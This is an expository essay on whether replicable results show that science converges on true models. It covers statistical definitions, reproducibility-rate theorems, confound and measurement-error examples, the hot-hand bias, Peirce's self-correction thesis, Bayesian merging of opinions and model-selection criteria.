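# Replication success and scientific truth: whether reproducible results mean that science converges on true models

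## The argument from replication to truth

Replicating a study means repeating it with new data to see whether its result recurs. Scientists often treat a result that recurs as established, and they often assume that a field whose results mostly recur is finding the truth. Philosophers and statisticians of science have asked whether either inference is sound. The second is broader because it concerns whether a whole community's beliefs move toward the truth over time.

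Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to fifty volunteers and a placebo to fifty others, reads everyone a list of words, and finds that the drug group recalls two more words on average. Twenty other laboratories repeat the experiment with their own volunteers, and in all twenty the drug group recalls more words. These results show at least that the procedure produces this difference when competent people carry it out. Most readers would also conclude that the drug improves memory, and some would add that the theory of memory that led the first laboratory to try the drug is correct. Each conclusion goes beyond the one before it, and the laboratories observed only the difference in word counts.

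The National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, use a picture from the theory of measurement in their report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019). Three arrows in a tight cluster near the rim of a target are precise but inaccurate. Someone who cannot see the bull's-eye can tell that the archer is consistent, but not that the archer's aim is good. Scientists are usually in that position, since they have no independent view of the truth to compare their results with. Inferring that a result is true because twenty laboratories agree on it therefore requires further premises.

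### Kinds of repetition

The twenty laboratories carried out direct replications, keeping as close as they could to the original design and method and changing little besides the volunteers. A conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different design, measure or method, for example by checking whether people who take the drug learn the way through an unfamiliar town faster. According to Stefan Schmidt's typology, which is widely cited in psychology and summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results*, direct replication is meant to guard against chance, flaws in the set-up and fraud, while conceptual replication is meant to check the underlying hypothesis. Real studies fall on a continuum between the two, and one survey of the literature counted 79 named types of replication.

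In computational reproduction, a second researcher reruns the analysis with the first laboratory's data and code to see whether the two-word difference appears again. This can expose a programming mistake, but because it involves no new volunteers, it cannot show whether the difference would appear in a fresh sample.

Readers who move between fields have to check what each author means by "reproducibility" and "replicability". Barba (2018) found different groups using terminologies "in utter contradiction with each other". Some make no distinction between the two words. Others, including the National Academies, use "reproducibility" for rerunning the original code on the original data and "replicability" for getting the same finding from new data. A third group reverses these meanings. Antunes and Hill (2024) recount in *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* that the Association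 for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, belonged to the third group until it swapped its definitions in 2020. Some well-known researchers had already switched, so two papers by the same person may use the same word in opposite senses.

*Minimum Viable Experiment to Replicate* (Devezer and Buzbas, 2025), a mathematical paper on replication, reserves the term "reproducibility" for results that recur in new data. A result's reproducibility rate is the long-run share of exact replications of one study that give the same result, where "exact" means that nothing that affects the outcome differs except the data. A field's replication rate is a different quantity. Researchers estimate it by repeating a sample of different published results, usually once each, and counting how many they judge to have replicated.

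### The statistical vocabulary

*Openness and Reproducibility* (Baumgaertner, Devezer and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its definitions with a large population of ravens, each black or white. With a few numbers added, the same example can illustrate most of the terms. A researcher wants to know the share of ravens that are black, π. The researcher catches n birds at random and counts b black ones.

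A statistical model is a set of assumptions that gives every possible outcome a probability. If each bird is black with the same probability π, whatever colour the other birds are, then

P(b black birds out of n) = C(n, b) × π^b × (1 − π)^(n − b),

where C(n, b) is the number of ways to pick b birds out of n. The true model is the one that actually generates the data. Suppose that ravens flock by colour and the researcher nets whole flocks. The birds in a catch are then no longer independent of one another, and the formula gives wrong probabilities for every value of π between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this misspecification: the researcher is analysing the data under a model, or choosing from a set of models, that leaves out the true one.

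A hypothesis test is a rule for deciding when data count against a default assumption, called the null hypothesis. Suppose the null hypothesis is that half of all ravens are black, and the rule is to reject it if at least eight of ten sampled ravens are black. If the null hypothesis is true, chance alone produces eight or more black birds about 5.5% of the time. This is the test's false positive rate, or how often it reports an effect when there is none. Many fields set it at 5%. The p-value of a result is the probability of getting a result at least that extreme if the null hypothesis is true. For nine black birds out of ten, it is about 1.1%.

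Effect size is how far the true value is from the null hypothesis. In the drug experiment it was two words. If 80% of the ravens are black, it is 30 percentage points. Power is the probability that a study detects a real effect, and it depends heavily on effect size. A sample of ten passes the test 68% of the time if 80% of the ravens are black, but only 17% of the time if 60% are. In the 60% case, the researcher would need many more birds to detect the difference reliably.

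Suppose the researcher has caught exactly eight black birds. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. Here it is 0.302 if the true share is 80% and 0.044 if the true share is 50%, so the data are about 6.9 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

It is tempting to read this ratio as the odds that the first hypothesis is true. To get those odds one also needs the base rate, which is the share of tested hypotheses that are true. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, combines the two:

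odds after the data = odds before the data × ratio of the likelihoods.

Suppose 80% of the birds are black in one raven population out of ten, and 50% are black in the other nine. Before the researcher catches any birds, the odds that the population is 80% black are 1 to 9. Catching eight black birds out of ten raises the odds to 6.9 to 9, a probability of 43%, so the hypothesis is still more likely false than true even though the sample passed the test.

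Often a reader knows only that a study got a positive result. The same rule then applies, with power and the false positive rate in place of the two likelihoods. Of 1,000 populations in these proportions, 100 have the effect, and the test detects it in 68 of them. The other 900 produce about 49 false positives. The odds that a positive result is correct are therefore 68 to 49, a probability of 58%. Berger, Sellke, Bayarri and Benjamin (2015) proposed that scientists report such odds of correct to incorrect rejections of the null hypothesis, instead of relying on p-values alone.

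The base rate, or the probability that a hypothesis is true before it is tested, can matter more than anything in the study itself. An appendix to the National Academies report gives the example of a result with a p-value of 0.01. Under the assumption most favourable to the hypothesis, this result raises its probability from 1% to about 13%, or from 50% to nearly 94%.

### Why scientists prize repetition

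Experimenters have long known that some effects appear in one laboratory for a while and then vanish for good. Requiring repeatable results keeps such effects out of the record. The best-known philosophical defence of this requirement comes from Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. Popper held that scientists test a theory by trying to refute it, and that only a reproducible effect can refute it, since "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". For example, the low-level hypothesis that white ravens nest on a certain cliff would refute the theory that all ravens are black if others could check it and it survived the checking, but a single white bird glimpsed at dusk would not.

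Popper required scientific results to be repeatable, but denied that any number of passed tests could establish a theory as true, or even as probable. A theory that passes severe tests is, in Popper's word, "corroborated" for the time being, and later tests may always overthrow it. Devezer and Buzbas criticize a "diagnostic ideal" on which replication separates true claims from false ones. They find this ideal widespread among today's reformers of scientific practice and trace it back to Popper's requirement, although Popper refused to infer that a theory is true from a repeatable result.

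Scientists fairly often make something like the inference from replication to truth. In 1986 the physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, contrary to the then-accepted theory. Laboratories around the world repeated the finding, and the two won a Nobel Prize in 1987. Davis-Stober et al. (2025), in *How can we make sound replication decisions*, treat it as beyond dispute that the ability to replicate findings and verify claims independently is "a cornerstone of science".

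In the replication crisis of the 2010s, researchers repeated large batches of published studies in psychology, medicine and related fields, and many of the results did not recur. Most observers blame journals' preference for positive findings, samples too small to detect effects reliably, and analysts who adjusted their methods until a result was statistically significant. They think fraud played only a small part.

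### The premises

Few authors state the whole inference from replication success to truth, though many rely on parts of it. Together, the parts form the following argument.

1. True results replicate and false ones do not.
2. The errors of separate replications are independent.
3. The true model is among those that the community tests, and the community tests it often enough.
4. The community keeps what replicates and drops what does not.
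5. Replicable effects lead to true explanations.
6. Measured replication rates show that all this is happening.

Conclusion: a field with high replication success converges on the truth.

Premise 1, the diagnostic ideal, is that true results have high reproducibility rates and false results have low ones, so an attempt to repeat a result also tests whether it is true.

Premise 2 makes positive results from twenty laboratories much more impressive than a positive result from one. If each laboratory runs a 5.5% risk of a false positive, and the risks are independent, the chance that all twenty get a false positive is 0.055²⁰, which is less than one in a trillion trillion. That calculation is invalid without independence, so Roger Peng and colleagues, in a passage that the National Academies quote, ask for independent investigators with their own data, analytical methods, laboratories and instruments.

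Premise 3 concerns the scientific community rather than single results. Scientists can only accept a model that somebody has proposed, and they have to choose which proposals to spend time on. The candidate set is the models that a community considers or is able to test. Premise 3 is that this set includes the true model and that scientists return to the true model often enough for the evidence to build up.

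Premise 4 requires researchers to hear about replications, believe them, and revise what they teach and build on. The National Academies describe this process when they write that replication helps "the self-correcting nature of science". In their account, a new report prompts retesting, which leads scientists to reconsider, affirm or extend the original result.

Premise 5 links an effect to its explanation, which is a separate claim. In the drug example, the effect is that people who take the drug recall more words. One explanation is that the drug speeds up memory storage, but others might fit the same word counts. Antunes and Hill express the usual confidence in this link when they write that a hypothesis grows stronger the more often teams around the world replicate it with different methods.

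Premise 6 is the only one about actual measurements. Large projects now estimate replication rates directly. For example, in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of 274 published claims and found the original pattern again, at a statistically significant level, for 151. People who take a high rate as a sign that a field is healthy use premise 6 and treat the rate as a measure of truth. So do people alarmed by the replication crisis, who take a low rate as a sign that much of a field's literature is false.

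In the conclusion, convergence means that the community comes to accept the true model and keeps it, or at least accepts it an ever larger share of the time. The National Academies list a similar idea among the assumptions of the scientific process, that a series of rigorous studies on one question "will offer successively ever-better approximations to the truth". A defender can also weaken most of the premises. For example, premise 1 could be that true results replicate more often than false ones. The argument might still work if the difference is large enough and the community repeats its studies often enough to notice it.

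## The reproducibility rate of a single result

Premise 1 of the argument is that true results have high reproducibility rates and false results have low ones. Once the rate is defined exactly, probability theory can show whether this is true.

Suppose a study gives the result r, and imagine an endless series of exact replications. Let I₁ equal 1 if the first replication also gives r and 0 if it gives anything else, and define I₂, I₃ and so on in the same way. After N replications, the share of matching results is

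φ_N = (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_N) / N.

*The logical structure of experiments lays the foundation for a theory of reproducibility* (Buzbas, Devezer and Baumgaertner, 2023) defines the reproducibility rate, φ, as the limit of φ_N as N grows, and proves that φ_N converges to φ with probability 1. Like the true share of black ravens, φ is a fixed number that researchers can estimate but never observe.

A "result" in this definition is one of a list of possible answers, such as "reject" and "do not reject", and a fixed rule assigns one answer to every possible sample. The same experiment can have very different reproducibility rates depending on which list is used. Suppose that the memory drug does add two words, and that volunteers' scores have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of five words. With fifty volunteers in each group, the drug group recalls more words in about 98% of exact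 replications, but the difference is statistically significant in only about 52%. Buzbas and colleagues give the extreme example of counting a replication as successful whenever its estimate is a real number, in which case every replication succeeds.

### What the rate depends on

The true model, the assumed model and the method determine φ. The earlier raven test, which rejects an even split of colours if at least eight of ten birds are black, can illustrate all three.

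The reproducibility rate of a rejection depends on the true model. If the hypothesis is that half of all ravens are black, a rejection recurs less often the closer the true share is to half. When the true share is 60%, rejecting the hypothesis is correct, but five out of six exact replications will fail to reject it.

The assumed model matters because the test's false positive rate of 5.5% assumes that the birds are independent. If the researcher instead nets a flock of ten birds that are all the same colour, and half of all flocks are black, the false positive rate is 50%, even though half of all ravens are still black and the test is the same.

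The rate also depends on the method. In the 80% case, a stricter rule that requires nine black birds lowers the rate of correct rejection from 68% to 38%. Sample size is also part of the method, since the researcher chooses it.

Buzbas and colleagues simulated eight versions of a raven study that differed only in the assumed model, the estimator and the sample size. The simulated world was the same in all eight and the original estimate was always exactly right, yet the reproducibility rates ranged from near 0 to high. One of the lowest rates came from a version with a sample of 30 and a Bayesian estimator, which combines the data with a prior expectation. The prior was centred on 1 and the true value was 10, so with such a small sample the prior pulled the estimates away from the true value.

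### Three propositions

*The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* (Devezer, Navarro and colleagues, 2021) proves the central theoretical results, three propositions about reproducibility rates. Each proof rests on a fairly simple idea.

Every result, true or false, has a reproducibility rate, φ. The proof starts from the fact that the order of exact replications does not affect the probabilities of their outcomes. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, an endless series of yes-or-no outcomes with this property behaves like repeated tosses of a coin with some fixed bias. By the law of large numbers, the share of successes approaches that bias, which is φ. The paper also shows that φ equals 1 only in very special problems, because every possible sample would have to lead to the same answer. This happens only if the data do not vary, the analysis ignores how they vary,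 or the "answer" covers every possibility. In any ordinary study, some exact replications of a true result will fail by chance.

Some true results have reproducibility rates arbitrarily close to 0, because for any true result one can choose a method that rarely returns it, such as an estimator with a large bias.

Some false results have reproducibility rates arbitrarily close to 1, because a method that hardly ever gives the true answer nearly always gives a false one. Devezer and colleagues mention a researcher who sets a test's false positive rate to 100%. The test then rejects every true null hypothesis, and so does every replication that uses the same setting. A more legitimate example is an estimator that statisticians deliberately bias to make it less variable. Its estimates are slightly wrong but agree with one another unusually well.

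These existence proofs refute the claim that reproducibility and truth always go together, but they don't show how common the counterexamples are. (Some of the same researchers had already seen both patterns in a simulated scientific community in 2019.) Judging how much the propositions matter in practice requires looking at mistakes that real researchers make.

### An illustration with a hidden confound

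The following figures are an illustration, not data. Two groups of n people take the memory test, and a replication succeeds if a two-sided test at the 5% level finds a significant difference. If the groups differ on average by d standard deviations, for whatever reason, a normal approximation gives

φ ≈ P(Z > 1.96 − d√(n/2)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The full calculation adds a small probability of a significant difference in the wrong direction.

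Suppose first that the drug works and that d is 0.4, a difference of two words if the standard deviation is five words. With 20 people per group, d√(n/2) is 1.26 and the reproducibility rate is about 24%. With 200 per group, the rate is 98%.

Now suppose that the drug does nothing, but that the assistants know who has taken it and read the list a little more slowly to those people. The slower reading raises their scores by one word, or 0.2 standard deviations. This is a confound, a difference between the groups other than the drug that affects the score. Any laboratory that follows the same procedure will reproduce the slow reading, so it is also a shared error, a flaw that recurs in every repetition and pushes the result the same way.

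| People per group | Drug works (0.4) | Drug does nothing, no confound | Drug does nothing, confound (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24% | 5% | 10% |
| 200 | 98% | 5% | 52% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5% | 99.4% |

Premise 1 holds up well here if there is no confound and the samples are reasonably large. With the confound, larger samples make the false result more replicable, because the test gets better at detecting a real difference between the groups that has nothing to do with the drug. Recruiting more people, the usual advice for improving replications, helps against chance but makes a shared error look more convincing. A replicator who judged by replication rate would rank a false claim tested on 1,000 people per group above a true one tested on 20.

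### Measurement error and the researcher who chases reproducibility

Devezer and colleagues simulated a less obvious shared error. A researcher wants to know how steeply one quantity, y, rises with another, x, and fits a straight line. The instrument that measures x is noisy, but the analysis treats its readings as exact. This is a case of misspecification, and a common one. Its effect is to flatten the line. On average the estimated slope is roughly

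true slope × variance of x / (variance of x + variance of the measurement error).

The simulations used true slopes of 2 and 20 and samples of 50 and 500. They measured how often a 95% confidence interval, which is designed to contain the true value 95% of the time, actually did so. As measurement error grew relative to the ordinary scatter in y, this share dropped toward zero. It dropped sooner in the larger samples, because more data give a narrower interval around the wrong value. In one simulated data set of 100 points with a true slope of 20, the faulty analysis gave an interval of 7.94 to 12.37, while a correct analysis gave 19.86 to 20.21.

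The paper then maps how often replications reproduce various wrong slopes at different levels of measurement error when the true slope is 20. The map shows a band of wrong slopes that are almost perfectly reproducible, and this band moves further from the true slope as measurement error increases. When measurement error is ten times the ordinary scatter, replications consistently find no effect.

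A researcher on this map who judges her work by how well it replicates might start with a slope about 13 units too low, which replicates poorly. She adjusts her design, perhaps by adopting a noisier measure or reducing the scatter in y, and the replication rate rises. She continues until any further change would lower it. By then the result is almost perfectly reproducible but still 13 units wrong. By another route, she ends up 15 units wrong with an equally high rate. The rate depends on how well her claim fits her instrument, so nothing she observes distinguishes the two results or shows how far either is from the truth.

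A more curious researcher would try a more accurate instrument. By the formula above, it would give a steeper slope, and the disagreement would strongly suggest that something was wrong. This comparison is a conceptual replication, and she would have to treat its "failure" as information. A researcher who wants only agreement has a reason to go back to the old instrument. Devezer and colleagues worry about this kind of incentive, because researchers may achieve high reproducibility for the wrong reasons if science rewards it for its own sake.

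### The hot hand

Studies that use the same statistical method can also share an error, and in one well-known case the error went unnoticed for three decades. Basketball players and fans believe in the "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next one. In 1985 the psychologists Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky tested this with 26 college players, most of whom took 100 shots each from a distance at which they would make about half. The players made 49% of their shots after three or more hits in a row and 45% after three or more misses. The difference was not statistically significant, and the psychologists concluded that the hot hand was a cognitive illusion. This became a textbook example of how people see patterns in randomness. Two later studies, one of professionals in a three-point shooting contest and one of Olympic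 players, also found no hot hand.

All three studies used a biased measure, as Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, proved. The bias already appears in three flips of a fair coin. Write down each flip that comes immediately after a head, and work out the share of heads among the flips written down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads |
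|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | undefined |
| TTH | none | undefined |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The average over the six sequences that have a share is (0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12, or about 42%. Most people, including many who know statistics well, expect 1/2.

The coin is fair, and four of the eight flips in the middle column are heads. Averaging by sequence distorts the result because it gives the single recorded tail in HTT as much weight as the two recorded heads in HHH combined. Heads tend to be in sequences with more recorded flips, so each head counts for less on average.

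In the basketball studies, each player's shots formed one sequence, and the researchers averaged the players' percentages. This made shooting look worse than it was after a run of hits and, by symmetry, better than it was after a run of misses. If a player takes 100 shots with a constant 50% chance of making each one, his percentage after three straight hits is expected to be about 8 points lower than his percentage after three straight misses. A gap near zero was therefore evidence of some streakiness, not of randomness as the psychologists had concluded.

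Miller and Sanjurjo corrected each player's figure in the original data, and the average difference rose from 3 to 13 percentage points. A 13-point difference is about the gap between the median three-point shooter in the top professional league and the best one. After the correction, 19 of the 25 players with usable data shot better after hits than after misses. For the Olympic players, Miller and Sanjurjo were refused the raw data and worked from the published averages. Each player had taken only 40 shots, which makes the bias about −20 points, so a raw difference of −2 became roughly +18. For the shooting contest, they collected 28 years of results instead of the original four and found a corrected difference of 8 points.

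In *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) accept that the bias is real but question how much the corrected data prove. They avoided the bias by comparing each player's record with random reshufflings of the same hits and misses. After correcting for testing 26 players at once, they found clear evidence of streakiness in one, who made 16 shots in a row directly after missing 15 out of 18. Without him, they saw little evidence against randomness in the 1985 experiment. They also calculated that all four controlled experiments they examined were too small to detect a realistic amount of streakiness. They quote the economist Daniel Benjamin, who wrote that the correction "re-opens–but does not answer" the question of whether people believe the hot hand is stronger than it is.

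The size of the real hot-hand effect is still uncertain, so the literature is not a proven case of a false result that replicates perfectly. But the bias is mathematically proven, and it is enough to undermine the agreement among the three studies, because each would probably have found little or no hot hand even if players were moderately streaky. Studying more players would not have helped, but recording longer sequences of shots would have, since the bias generally shrinks as sequences get longer.

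### Replications that are not exact

Hardly any real replications are exact. The hot-hand replications, for example, used different players, settings and numbers of shots. A non-exact replication differs from the original in ways that change its chance of success. Buzbas and colleagues prove that the share of successes in a series of such replications converges to the average of the replications' own rates, not to φ. In their raven simulation, one original study had a rate close to 0, but replicators who did not know its estimator or sample size, and chose at random among the eight versions, would have estimated its rate at about 60%.

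It can be hard to tell why a replication failed. In a 1975 experiment, Duncan Godden and Alan Baddeley found that people remembered words better in the place where they had learned them, whether on land or under water. A replication published in 2021 found no such advantage. But a television crew was filming it, and according to the psychologist Ira Hyman, its design differed from the original in ways that earlier research suggests would remove the effect. The replication may have failed by chance, because of these changes, or because the original claim was wrong, and the result alone is not enough to tell which.

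A newer paper asks what a tally of successes can reveal when replications vary. Buzbas and Devezer (2026), in *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable*, start from the point that a theory rarely specifies every detail of an experiment, and that each way of filling in the details has its own rate. Let μ be the average of these rates, and let ρ measure how much they vary, from 0 if they are all equal to 1 if every rate is either 0 or 1. Suppose that a whole series of m replications settles the details once and then shares a single rate. The variance of the estimated average is then

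μ(1 − μ) × [1/m + ρ(m − 1)/m].

As m grows, this variance approaches μ(1 − μ)ρ rather than zero. The paper compares this to taking many readings from one thermometer, which cannot reveal that the thermometer runs hot. With 50 exact replications, a result with a true rate of 80% would usually show 70–90% successes, and one with a true rate of 20% would show 10–30%. If ρ is 0.15, those ranges widen to 46–100% and 0–54%, which overlap.

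The overlap comes from a model that Buzbas and Devezer call unrealistic. In real projects, they say, each laboratory fills in the details for itself and usually reports one verdict. Under that assumption, adding laboratories still makes the estimate of the average success rate more precise, as quickly as adding exact replications would. But their verdicts can't be used to measure how much the rate varies between laboratories. If half of the replications succeed, every laboratory may have had an even chance, or half of them may have used a design that always works and the other half one that never does. The safer conclusion is that the share of successes estimates an average over the replicators' designs, which may be far from the original study's rate.

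### When reproducibility does track truth

A defender of premise 1 can object that these are contrived exceptions and that no sensible scientist thinks replication is infallible. *The Torture of Straw Men*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, makes a similar charge against a 2021 paper by Devezer and colleagues. The charge is partly fair. Devezer and colleagues do quote reformers who make strong claims, including one group who wrote that findings that do not replicate are "worse than fairy tales", but they also quote the milder view that replication increases confidence in a claim, which an existence proof does not refute. Nobody runs tests with a false positive rate of 100%, either, but noisy instruments, confounds and biased estimators are ordinary problems, and the hot-hand studies were careful work by respected researchers.

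The 2021 paper lists conditions that a study has to meet for true results to be reproducible and false ones not to be. In plainer terms:

- The true answer is among the answers that the analysis can give.
- The assumed model correctly describes how the data arise.
- The statistic that the researcher calculates carries information about the quantity in question.
- The data are informative enough to tell its possible values apart.
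- The settings of the method, such as the significance level, suit its purpose.
- The method has no unknown bias.
- The sample represents the population.

Devezer and colleagues call these conditions necessary and leave open whether any set of conditions is sufficient. "Necessary" seems too strong for some of them, because a wrong model can still support a modest conclusion. In their regression example, moderate measurement error roughly halved the slope but left it clearly positive. The claim that y rises with x is true and would replicate nearly every time under the faulty analysis, although the claim that the slope is 20 would almost never replicate.

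For a simple yes-or-no test that meets the conditions, a correct rejection of the null hypothesis has a reproducibility rate equal to the test's power, and a false rejection has one equal to the false positive rate. In the drug illustration with 200 people per group and no confound, these rates are 98% and 5%. So premise 1 is false as a general law, but its weaker form, that true results replicate more often than false ones, holds when power is well above the false positive rate and no shared error interferes.

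Direct replications are poorly suited to checking that last requirement because they keep the original procedure, instrument and analysis. Researchers have to look for shared errors in other ways, such as using a better instrument, not telling the assistants which participants took the drug, or trying the analysis on data for which they already know the answer. For example, simulating a few thousand players, each flipping a fair coin 100 times, would have revealed the hot-hand bias.

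## What it means to converge on a true model

Some false results replicate well, but a defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't depend on any single result. A community that keeps testing and correcting its mistakes for decades may still end up with the truth. But people mean several things by "ending up with the truth", and a community can achieve one without achieving another.

### Four ways of reaching the truth

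*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2019) analyses a field that always has one consensus model. At each step, a scientist proposes a rival, collects new data and compares the two, and the one that does better becomes the consensus. The paper defines three measures of success. The mean first passage time is the average number of steps the field takes to first accept the true model. Stickiness is the probability that the true model, once accepted, remains the consensus after the next step. The long-run share is the fraction of time for which the true model is the consensus.

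A field can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose, as an illustration, that a field with a false consensus switches to the true model with probability 5% at each step, and that a field with the true model keeps it with probability 90%. It then finds the truth after 20 steps on average, and the truth looks fairly secure once found. But in the long run the field must enter the true model as often as it leaves it, so the long-run share s satisfies

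s × 0.10 = (1 − s) × 0.05,

which gives s = 1/3. The field accepts a false model two thirds of the time.

The field in this illustration doesn't converge, however long it continues. *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem* (Lin and Zhang, 2018) gives the standard definitions. A method converges in probability if its chance of giving the true answer approaches 1 as the data accumulate. It converges almost surely if, with probability 1, it gives the true answer every time after some point. The field's chance of giving the true answer stays at a third, because each new study is as fallible as the last and the field doesn't use the earlier ones. A field that pooled its data, or ran ever larger studies, could do better.

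The fourth sense is getting ever closer to the truth, perhaps without reaching it. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce compared inquiry to calculating π, where each new decimal place reduces the error but never eliminates it. *Charles Peirce's Limit Concept of Truth* (Legg, 2014) discusses the philosopher W. V. Quine's objection that "nearer than" is defined for numbers but not for theories. Legg answers that scientists routinely compare theories by their predictions, and that a theory which adds a successful new prediction to an old one is nearer to the truth. Theories often add false predictions too. By the science of the day, Copernicus's system wrongly implied that Mercury and Venus would change noticeably in size over the year, but it gained followers because its successes were so novel. Legg trusts later inquiry to remove such errors, as Galileo and Kepler did in this case.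 This hope is reasonable, but it assumes some of the convergence that Quine was questioning.

### Peirce's self-correcting method

Peirce also gave the classic reason for expecting convergence. He imagined an ancient Greek who has seen the tide rise every half-day and concludes that it always will. According to Lin's *Convergence to the Truth* (2024), Peirce justified this conclusion by the method used to reach it, which, "persisted in, must eventually correct any error that it leads us into".

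Lin makes the idea of converging on the truth precise with the question of whether all ravens are black. An observer looks at ravens one by one, assuming that a non-black raven will eventually turn up if there is one. The observer answers "yes" until that happens and "no" from then on. This method eventually reaches the right answer whether or not all ravens are black, but nobody can say in advance when, since the first non-black raven might be the tenth bird or the ten-millionth. Lin calls this pointwise convergence. Uniform convergence would require a single number of birds that is enough in every case, and no method can achieve that here.

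Rudolf Carnap objected that a guarantee about the long run places no limits on the short run. A method could give absurd answers for the first million ravens and still converge. Lin replies by also requiring stability, which means that a method never abandons the right answer once it has given it. Suppose a method answers "no" to the question "Are all ravens black?" after seeing only black ravens. That answer is correct if a white raven exists, and the white raven could be arbitrarily far off, so a stable method must keep answering "no" for as long as it sees only black ravens. But then it never reaches the right answer if all ravens are in fact black. A method that is both convergent and stable can therefore never answer "no" on the evidence of black ravens alone, even at the start. This answers Carnap's objection well, though it still sets no deadline for reaching the right answer.

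Laudan's *Peirce and the trivialization of the self-corrective thesis* (1981) raises an objection that matters more for a scientific community. As reported in Bakalis's *Philosophical and Historical Dimensions of Charles S. Peirce's Self-Corrective Thesis (SCT)* (2010), the objection is that Peirce set out to show that all the methods of science correct themselves but showed this only for "quantitative induction", the estimation of a proportion from a sample. An estimate of the share of black ravens improves as the random sample grows, but no comparable law guarantees that scientists will think of a better theory when the old one fails. Laudan distinguished the strong thesis that science has a method for finding a replacement closer to the truth from the weaker thesis that it has a method for determining whether a proposed replacement is closer.

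Bakalis defends Peirce by arguing that a failed test sends the inquirer back to revise the hypothesis. In one of his examples, a chemist assumes a substance is pure table salt, finds that it melts at 780°C instead of about 801°C, and concludes that the salt is impure. The correction is easy because impure salt is an obvious next guess. Laudan's objection stands where nobody has a good next guess. It is an objection to premise 3, that the true model is among those the community tests.

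Mayo (2017), in *Peircean Induction and the Error-Correcting Thesis*, reads Peirce as a theorist of severe testing. A hypothesis passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have exposed an error if the hypothesis were false. Replication helps expose errors due to chance because, as Mayo says, researchers who wrongly reject a true null hypothesis will rarely get such a significant result again. It does not expose an error that the replications share, such as the assistants' slow reading in the drug example. By Mayo's definition, large replications that repeat the slow reading are not severe tests of the claim that the drug works, because the claim would probably pass them even if it were false.

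### Bayesian convergence and mere agreement

Bayesian statisticians describe beliefs as probabilities. A person starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and uses Bayes's rule to turn it into a posterior probability as data arrive. Priors can differ widely between people, but Bayesians usually argue that enough shared evidence will make the differences unimportant.

If the models in a finite list make different predictions about a series of independent observations, the posterior probability of the true model approaches 1 as observations accumulate, provided that its prior probability is not zero. A model with a prior of zero stays at zero, because the odds form of Bayes's rule multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio. A community that has never thought of the true model is in much the same position as one that gives it a prior of zero.

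Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a much more general theorem in 1982. If the evidence is rich enough to distinguish any two possible worlds, then a Bayesian's probability for any hypothesis in a suitable formal language goes to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false. This happens with probability 1 according to the Bayesian's own prior. The theorem therefore shows that Bayesians must expect to find the truth, but it does not guarantee that they will find it in a world to which their prior gave no probability.

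An earlier theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, concerns two probability distributions over the same stream of data. If every event with positive probability under the first also has positive probability under the second (absolute continuity), then with probability 1 under the first, their predictions become arbitrarily close as the data come in. Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* (2022), points out that the theorem can be read in two ways. If the first distribution gives the true chances and the second is a person's prior, the person's beliefs come to match the truth. If both are people's priors, the two people come to agree.

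People can converge on the same model even if it is false. Suppose Ann thinks there is a 25% chance that a coin is fair and a 75% chance that it lands heads one time in three, while Ben gives each possibility 50%. If either possibility is true, enough tosses will make both of them almost certain of it. But if the coin really lands heads 45% of the time, they will both become almost certain that it is fair, because 45% is closer to a half than to a third. They will then agree on a false model despite reasoning correctly from the same data.

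Peirce distinguished agreement from truth. In a passage that the student newspaper Cherwell (2025) quotes, he allowed that human perversity might lead everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as humanity lasts, but he denied that this would change what is true.

### Choosing between models

Many scientists never assign probabilities to models and instead compare them by a score. A model with more adjustable parameters nearly always fits the data better, so the score has to penalise complexity. Two common ones are

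Akaike's criterion = −2 ln L + 2k,

Schwarz's criterion = −2 ln L + k ln n,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. The model with the lower score wins.

Schwarz's criterion is consistent, which means that its probability of selecting the true model approaches 1 as the sample grows, if the true model is a candidate. Akaike's criterion is not consistent, because its penalty for each extra parameter doesn't grow with the sample. Suppose that the true model competes with a version that has one unnecessary parameter. In large samples, chance improves the larger model's fit enough to outweigh Akaike's penalty about 16% of the time, however large the sample is. Schwarz's penalty grows with the sample, so his criterion selects the larger model about 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.2% with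 10,000.

The 2019 paper by Devezer and colleagues lists three conditions under which statistical theory promises that repeated tests on independent data will select the true model more often than any other:

1. The true model exists and is in the candidate set.
2. The signal in the data is detectable.
3. The method is reliable and its assumptions are met.

Under these conditions, true results are also reproducible at a constant rate. The model selected most often could still lose a large share of the tests, so the guarantee is limited. It also assumes that the true model gets tested, but a community's search strategy can leave that model untested even when it is in the candidate set.

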